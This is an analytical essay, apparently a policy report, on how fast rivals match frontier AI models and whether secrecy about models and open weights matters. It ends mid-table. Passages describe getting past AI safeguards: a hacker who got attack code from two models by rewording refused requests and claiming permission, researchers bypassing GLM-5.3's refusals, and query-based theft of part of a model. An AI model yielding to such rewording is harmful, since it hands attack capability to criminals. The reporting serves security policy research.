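OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's announcement included no instructions for reproducing the model, and the company hid the raw steps from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts. It also published graphs showing that scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

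A rival therefore learned roughly which method to use, that it worked, and that it was worth a lot of compute. The Smyth Report had given similar help. Several companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, showed their own reasoning models before the end of 2024.

The announcement left open the hardest practical question, which was what to reward. In a well-known 2023 paper, OpenAI researchers had favoured grading every step of a solution. DeepSeek tried that, as well as a search technique similar to the one behind Google's Go-playing program, but could not make either work well at scale. In January 2025 it reported that a much simpler scheme was enough. DeepSeek rewarded its experimental model R1-Zero mainly for correct final answers, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer,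 said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, so DeepSeek may have had help beyond the o1 launch.

OpenAI's launch had helped companies that could afford many failed experiments. DeepSeek's paper then spread the method much further and helped students too. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing.

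Products can also reveal technical details. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that carefully chosen queries from a customer's account could recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This also revealed the models' internal width, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The technique recovers only a small part of a model, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder.

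Rivals sometimes get hints of an advance before it is released. In November 2023, ten months before o1 appeared, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff were excited about an internal project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Researchers elsewhere immediately began guessing in public how it worked.

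## How long do rivals take to match a frontier model?

DeepSeek took about four months to match the first version of OpenAI's o1. For models from 2026, published estimates of how long rivals take to catch up range from a few weeks to ten months. Two estimates for the same model can differ by half a year, mainly because people use different tests and count from different dates.

### Counting the months

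The simplest method is to compare the dates on which models first reach a given score. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) does this for 17 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). It measures how long after the first closed model passes a threshold, such as 50 percent, the first open-weight model passes it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for every threshold that o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 the first open-weight model.

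This method measures how long ago closed models could first do what the best open models do now, but it can't measure how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, because open models haven't matched them yet.

A single benchmark becomes useless once most models score near 100 percent, so some researchers combine many. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with a technique from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each plus or minus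 28. GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times as high.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a similar composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this describes how difficult a task the model can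 do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

Time horizons are a poor way to compare US and Chinese models, because METR had tested few Chinese models by mid-2026. The latest Chinese model on its list was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A reader who commented on *How far behind are open models?* put that model's horizon at 58 minutes, level with an Anthropic model from February 2025, which would mean a lag of more than eight months.

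### Why one model can have several lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as US models that were then two months old. CAISI found it about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public. V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a mathematics competition, 97 percent to 92, but lost on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, 44 percent to 60.

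The most likely explanation is that developers train to the test, either by letting published questions into the training data or by training on very similar ones. The threshold method shows the same pattern across many models, with open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real work is probably longer still.

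Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. Testers often run open models on an outside company's servers to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI funded one of the private mathematics benchmarks and has access to most of its problems. For both reasons, the real lag may be shorter than eight to ten months.

Time horizons have a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

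The lag also depends on which earlier model counts as the match. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore came more than eight months after GPT-5, the model just below it, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, the one just above. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead. Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind the best OpenAI model of the same week, a lag of between six and seven months at 14 points a year. All of these lags are within Epoch's margin of error, since its interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

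All these lags are based on release dates, but companies may hold a model for months before releasing it. Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on another composite index about ten weeks after Anthropic released Opus. The online post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* notes that Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos model in February, and estimates the true lag at about six months.

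Outsiders can rarely check what a company is holding back. In October 2026 METR got unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A company in that position could extend its lead using a model that nobody outside has seen, and the extra lead would show up in release dates only later.

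Models are also better at some tasks than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 finished just behind those two on many other benchmarks.

A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 was therefore far behind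 the frontier in carrying out cyberattacks, even though it was level with it in another skill.

News reports often express the US–China gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gave 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6 percent for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. In October the state-run newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent. Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 scored 90 percent on graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on abstract puzzles they scored 46 and 79. CAISI placed the two models eight months apart, yet an average of easy tests would show them as nearly equal.

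### The newest estimates

Leading US companies are weeks apart. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scores between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. The 1.3-point difference is about five weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and it is smaller than the margin of error, so these scores can't show which company was ahead. Meta followed in April with a model at 155.1, about two months behind Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, Google and Anthropic each took about a year to match GPT-4.

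Epoch AI finds that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's trend lines for the leading US and Chinese models, fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, are about eight months apart. Both organisations' methods are open to the objections above. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Only four months earlier, Kimi K3 had prompted headlines about the end of the American lead.

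Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Epoch, 2026). Their estimate the previous October was three months. They also report an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of about seven months, so the four-month figure is probably low.

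AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking skills and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated network attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

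The sources disagree about whether open models are catching up. AISI found that they are, Epoch found them slipping slightly further behind, and *How far behind are open models?* found the lag growing since DeepSeek-R1. The US–China and closed–open gaps also overlap heavily. Most of the best open models since mid-2024 have been Chinese, and counting only Chinese models barely changes the threshold results after that date. The two sets of estimates therefore largely measure the same few companies and should not count as independent evidence.

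### Seven matches

| Earlier model | Later model | Lag | How testers judged the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months | Meta's own benchmark results |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months | Thresholds on several benchmarks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months | CAISI's composite score |
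| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 5 months | AISI's short hacking tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Under 7 months | AISI's simulated network attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months | AISI's short hacking tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | About 5 weeks | Arena's website-building ranking |

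Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model that most people considered a match for GPT-4. Meta released it 23 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model, more than the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

The lag between o1 and R1 depends just as much on the starting date. In its own results, DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released about six weeks earlier. But on Epoch's index, even an updated R1 from May 2025 scores 142.2, below the full o1's 142.7. By that measure, DeepSeek needed more than five months to match it.

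GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, caught up with models that AISI had described as improving quickly. But AISI warns that this does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had measured.

### Why rivals catch up

Rivals catch up in AI for several of the same reasons they did with the atomic bomb. A follower knows that the result is possible, can read the same published research, and may rediscover what was left unpublished, as DeepSeek did with the training method behind o1. It can also hire people who have done the work before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights are valuable and easy to pass on because they are often short and useful in many kinds of model.

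A follower also needs less compute than the leader did. If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given performance every eight months, a company that trains an equally good model six months after the leader needs about 60 percent as much compute.

Moonshot apparently needed far less compute than that. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. General progress in methods explains only a small part of the difference. Moonshot's engineers may have been unusually efficient, or the score may reflect training to the test. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could also be badly wrong, since Epoch labels it speculative. Moonshot may also have learned from other companies' models.

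### The distillation dispute

A company can distil a rival's model by sending it a very large number of prompts through ordinary customer accounts. It then gets some of the benefit of the rival's training without knowing how the rival did it.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and no law forbids the technique as such. The American complaint is about using distillation to build competing models, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use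 restrict.

Distillation's share of the catch-up is much harder to estimate. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their engineering.

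The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing attacks. Companies set the public versions of their strongest models to refuse most requests for attacks, so a distiller could collect plenty of excellent website code but few working attacks. Kimi K3's uneven skills fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into the model's hacking skills.

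Kimi K3 appeared about five weeks after Fable 5, which left Moonshot very little time to collect Fable 5's answers and retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them. Moonshot had probably done most of the training before Fable 5 was on sale, although it could have distilled earlier American models. DeepSeek's work on reasoning models also showed that Chinese developers have skills of their own. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, most of all in the last stage of training, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main reason the lag is short.

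The answer matters for secrecy because a government could prevent distillation, but not rediscovery, by keeping a model away from customers. If Washington is right that distillation is the main way rivals catch up, they would take much longer to match a model that outsiders could not use.

### What a lag is worth

The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizons of leading public models now double about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind on the same curve, the leader's time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times the follower's.

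| Lag | Leader's horizon as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The best public models reached about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks in November 2026.

The calculation assumes that the follower improves in the same way as the leader, so that a lag measured on other tests also holds for METR's tasks. That is doubtful, because V4's lag was two, five or eight months depending on the test. The calculation also assumes a steady doubling time, but doubling times vary by subject. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a seven-month lag gives a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.8. Two later models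 beat AISI's trend by a wide margin.

Errors in the horizons matter less, as long as they affect both models equally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that mistakes in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For a seven-month lag, changing the doubling time by 10 percent in either direction gives a ratio of about 3.4 to 4.5 between the two models' horizons.

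Comparisons between two particular models are much less certain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A four-month lag could easily go undetected with an interval that wide.

The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in practical usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, both at 80 percent success. A constant exaggeration would cancel out of the ratio, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark one. A follower several months behind would then have a smaller disadvantage on real work than on METR's tasks. METR's horizons also cover only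 tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, so a long horizon does not imply good research judgement.

If the doubling times are roughly right, a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time as seven months. The leader's horizon was 2.7 times as long as that of a follower ten months behind at that pace, and is 2.6 times as long as that of a follower only five months behind at the current pace.

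## Do open-weight models make secrecy pointless?

When a developer publishes the weights of a model that is a few months behind the frontier, everyone else is only a few months behind too, including university laboratories, small companies and criminals who could never have trained the model themselves. Some writers on security conclude that trying to keep powerful models away from dangerous people is a waste of effort.

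### The case that secrecy is moot

The argument has four premises. First, nobody can recall a released model. According to AISI, the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that anything dangerous inside the weights, including nuclear data, can't be recalled either. Second, users can modify the model, for instance by undoing the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Third, open-weight developers often publish their methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done, which helps rivals build the next model. Finally, each strong release raises the level of ability that anyone can have for the cost of running a free model. That level never falls, because the old files stay available.

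Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should shift effort from guardrails and export bans to securing their own and companies' systems.

One of his examples is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit his résumé on the server he attacked from. He gave the models vague prompts and let them find weak points and write the attack code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

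Both of those models were closed. Uren believes the man could now do just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, though Uren does not describe testing this. If he is right, hiding a frontier model does nothing to stop ordinary break-ins at poorly defended companies. The case is weak evidence about harder attacks on well-defended targets, where the newest models still have an advantage.

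*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds a political objection. When the United States restricts its closed models, other countries have more reason to build on open ones. Singapore's national AI programme already uses Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Restrictions may therefore increase demand for open models, which limit what secrecy can achieve.

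### What lies above the floor

Supporters of restriction accept that secrecy cannot protect anything below the floor. They argue that it protects the abilities between the floor and the frontier, which may include the ones that matter most. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for cyber defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic calls it a head start. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, uses the term "differential access" for giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it.

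Even Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, agrees that the band exists. He thinks people have repeatedly exaggerated the danger of open weights. But in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that although the best open models keep pace on well-known benchmarks, they are less reliable than closed ones as agents in varied situations.

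Suppose a frontier model passes a dangerous threshold, and open-weight models would pass it L months later if the first model were not secret. Keeping the first model secret gives its owner those L months in which the public lacks the ability. Secrecy may also change the lag. It can lengthen the lag by denying rivals outputs to distil and hints to follow, or shorten it by frightening them into trying harder. If secrecy changes the lag by d months, the public lacks the ability for L + d months, where d is negative if the lag shortens.

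The lag before a new ability spreads is useful only if defenders act during it. Suppose they need ten months of steady work to repair the software that the ability threatens. They would finish half of it in a five-month lag, and 70 percent if secrecy added two months. The added delay is long enough to complete a job that takes a week, but it helps very little with replacing the equipment in a country's power stations, which takes many years.

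After T + L, the owner may have a better model, and so a new band to protect. Whether that helps depends on the ability. Once a free model can break into a small company's network, that company is at risk however good the newest closed model is, and Uren's argument applies. But some abilities matter because they are better than an opponent's. A defender searching code for flaws wants a better model than the attacker has, and an army wants a better one than its enemy has. In those cases, a lead of a few months stays valuable for as long as the leader can renew it.

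### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to a real test. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that the model was too good at hacking for a general release, and instead gave access to a group of defenders through Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It wanted the defenders to find and patch flaws before this model, or one like it, became widely available.

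The same article explains that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training on security tasks. Anthropic therefore had no secret hacking technique to protect, and any developer whose models kept improving could expect a similar result. OpenAI was already finishing a comparable model on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

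The value of L depends on which skill counts as the threshold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates discovering a vulnerability (a weakness in software) from developing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of it). For discovery, the lag may have been close to zero. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. But these studies are weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because recognising a flaw someone else has already found is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

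Open models took longer to catch up in writing exploits. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on CAISI and AISI's test of browser attacks, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A few weeks later, on 14 August, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu then released them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

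On 29 September Anthropic announced that the head start was over, writing that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By that measure, a comparable free model appeared less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

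Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares it with the closed frontier on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec also reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code to test vulnerability discovery, GLM-5.3 often remembered the original code, which contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it makes all such scores less reliable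 without clearly favouring either side.

Tests of the next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed most of the remaining doubt. Moonshot published its weights in early November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new simulated networks that were better defended than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, so an open model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview within seven months of its announcement. For attacks of this kind, L was therefore between five and seven months.

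### What the delay achieved

Glasswing's members used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing them has gone much more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. If all 217 fixes came in the seven months after April, the rate was 31 a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,866 would take about 13 years.

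That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Large companies may have fixed flaws in their own products without listing them, and maintainers presumably started with the most serious ones. Still, it suggests that there were too few people to write, check and install repairs. Doubling the number of maintainers would have helped much more than two more months of secrecy.

Fixing a flaw also creates a risk. Developers of open-source software usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users, into attacks that worked on six recent versions. The computing cost about $1,000. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal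 saved passwords. So a defender who writes a fix before open models catch up may still lose the advantage if users install it late.

Even so, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month since its release, Blanco reports. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. There may also have been no reported attacks because Glasswing had fixed the most important flaws.

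Anthropic's decision probably caused little of the delay. If the company had sold Mythos Preview behind safeguards in April, Zhipu and Moonshot would probably have caught up at about the same time, or slightly sooner if they could have distilled it. The restriction mainly changed who could use the model in the meantime. Its strictest form lasted only nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use on 9 June.

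Withholding the model may also have spurred rivals. In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not let the United States alone possess, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?* Two months later, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Both companies had something to sell, and Z.ai had probably begun its work before April. But their statements make it risky to assume that d, the effect of secrecy on the lag, is always positive.

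### What a download leaves out

A person who downloads the weights still needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At eight bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so a user would need at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, far more hardware than Uren's desktop computer. GLM-5.3 comes closer to his prediction, because its 320 billion parameters would fit on as few as four such chips.

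Renting compute is cheap, however. In July, AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost a criminal $46,000, so the need for compute is a weak barrier to crime. It is a much stronger barrier for a government that wants to run many thousands of copies on research for months, because that takes data centres.

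The weights also come without the training data or the full recipe. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training, where Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. To repeat that training on another model, someone with the weights would have to build a similar collection of tasks.

Moonshot tried to use this gap as a safety measure by cutting hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing a skill should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because an attacker has to supply the missing training. Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time. But AISI's result shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of its skill.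 A model that writes fewer exploits can still attack a network well, using stolen passwords and weaknesses that other people have documented.

Lambert adds that a modern model needs tools and infrastructure around it, and expects that Anthropic has made advances there too. Such software is useful but hard to keep secret for long. For example, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code.

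Most importantly, having a model's weights does not give anyone its successor. AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and the company was already working on later ones when open models matched Mythos 5. A government project that wants to stay ahead would therefore do better to protect the methods and staff behind the next model than to guard old weights for years.

### Will open releases continue?

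The AI capability available to everyone will keep rising only if capable developers keep publishing weights, and most of the best developers doing so are Chinese. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 policy analysts were already warning that Beijing might change its rules as the models improved.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until a final list takes effect, companies must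 register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft therefore protects existing releases better than new ones. A new model's weights are not public until the developer posts them, so the first release might still need a licence, even if a simple one. Officials who read the rule that way could delay or refuse a dangerous release while still supporting open models.

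Chinese companies have also begun to withhold or delay the release of some model weights. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only through its own services. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for more than a week before publishing its weights. These delays are short compared with a lag of five months, but they show that the companies now have a procedure for withholding a model, and they could withhold one for longer if it alarmed them or the government.

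Commercial incentives still favour openness, and RUSI also sees free models as a possible source of influence for China. A breakthrough could make secrecy more attractive than openness. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, an online post from April, guesses that the Chinese government would probably have taken the model for covert use if a Chinese laboratory had reached Mythos's level first.

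American policy has mostly favoured open weights. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged companies to release them but left the choice to developers. In 2026 the government became stricter about closed models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme to give officials first access to models that meet a classified threshold. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all customers.

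*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Washington could forbid American developers to release such models, or order Hugging Face, an American company, to take them down. But neither measure would stop Chinese developers from hosting their models elsewhere, or people who had already downloaded a copy from sharing it. The United States would need Beijing's cooperation to keep the models that anyone can download from becoming more capable.

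If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, criminals and countries without their own AI companies would fall further behind each month, and American secrecy would hold them back for longer. It wouldn't hold China back any longer than it does now, because Chinese developers would still have the models and could give them to the state. American and British evaluators would also be unable to download and test new Chinese models, which is their easiest way of measuring China's progress.

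## Which AI knowledge can be guarded, and at what cost?

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but anyone who knows a training idea still remembers it after leaving work. Data recipes, staff skill and compute need other kinds of protection. Some of these protections are cheap, but others would change how researchers live.

### A large file in a few places

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. It concluded that a model's weights are easier to defend than its architecture, the plan of its network. One reason is that the weights file is so large. Another is that an engineer can remember an architecture, and many more people need to know it. Most people who work with the weights only need to query or adjust the model, and a restricted program can do that for them without letting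 them copy the weights.

Suppose the servers that hold a one-terabyte model can send out only 10 kilobytes per second. That is enough for about 1,700 words of text per second, but a thief would need more than three years to copy the whole model at that rate. The thief could copy a 50-kilobyte description of how to train the model in five seconds.

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause very little disruption, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work. Which view is right probably depends on who uses the model, because a company with millions of customers has to send out far more text than a laboratory that keeps its model for its own staff.

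### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. In a 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attackers and worked out what it would take to protect insights against them.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | Main additions for weights | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
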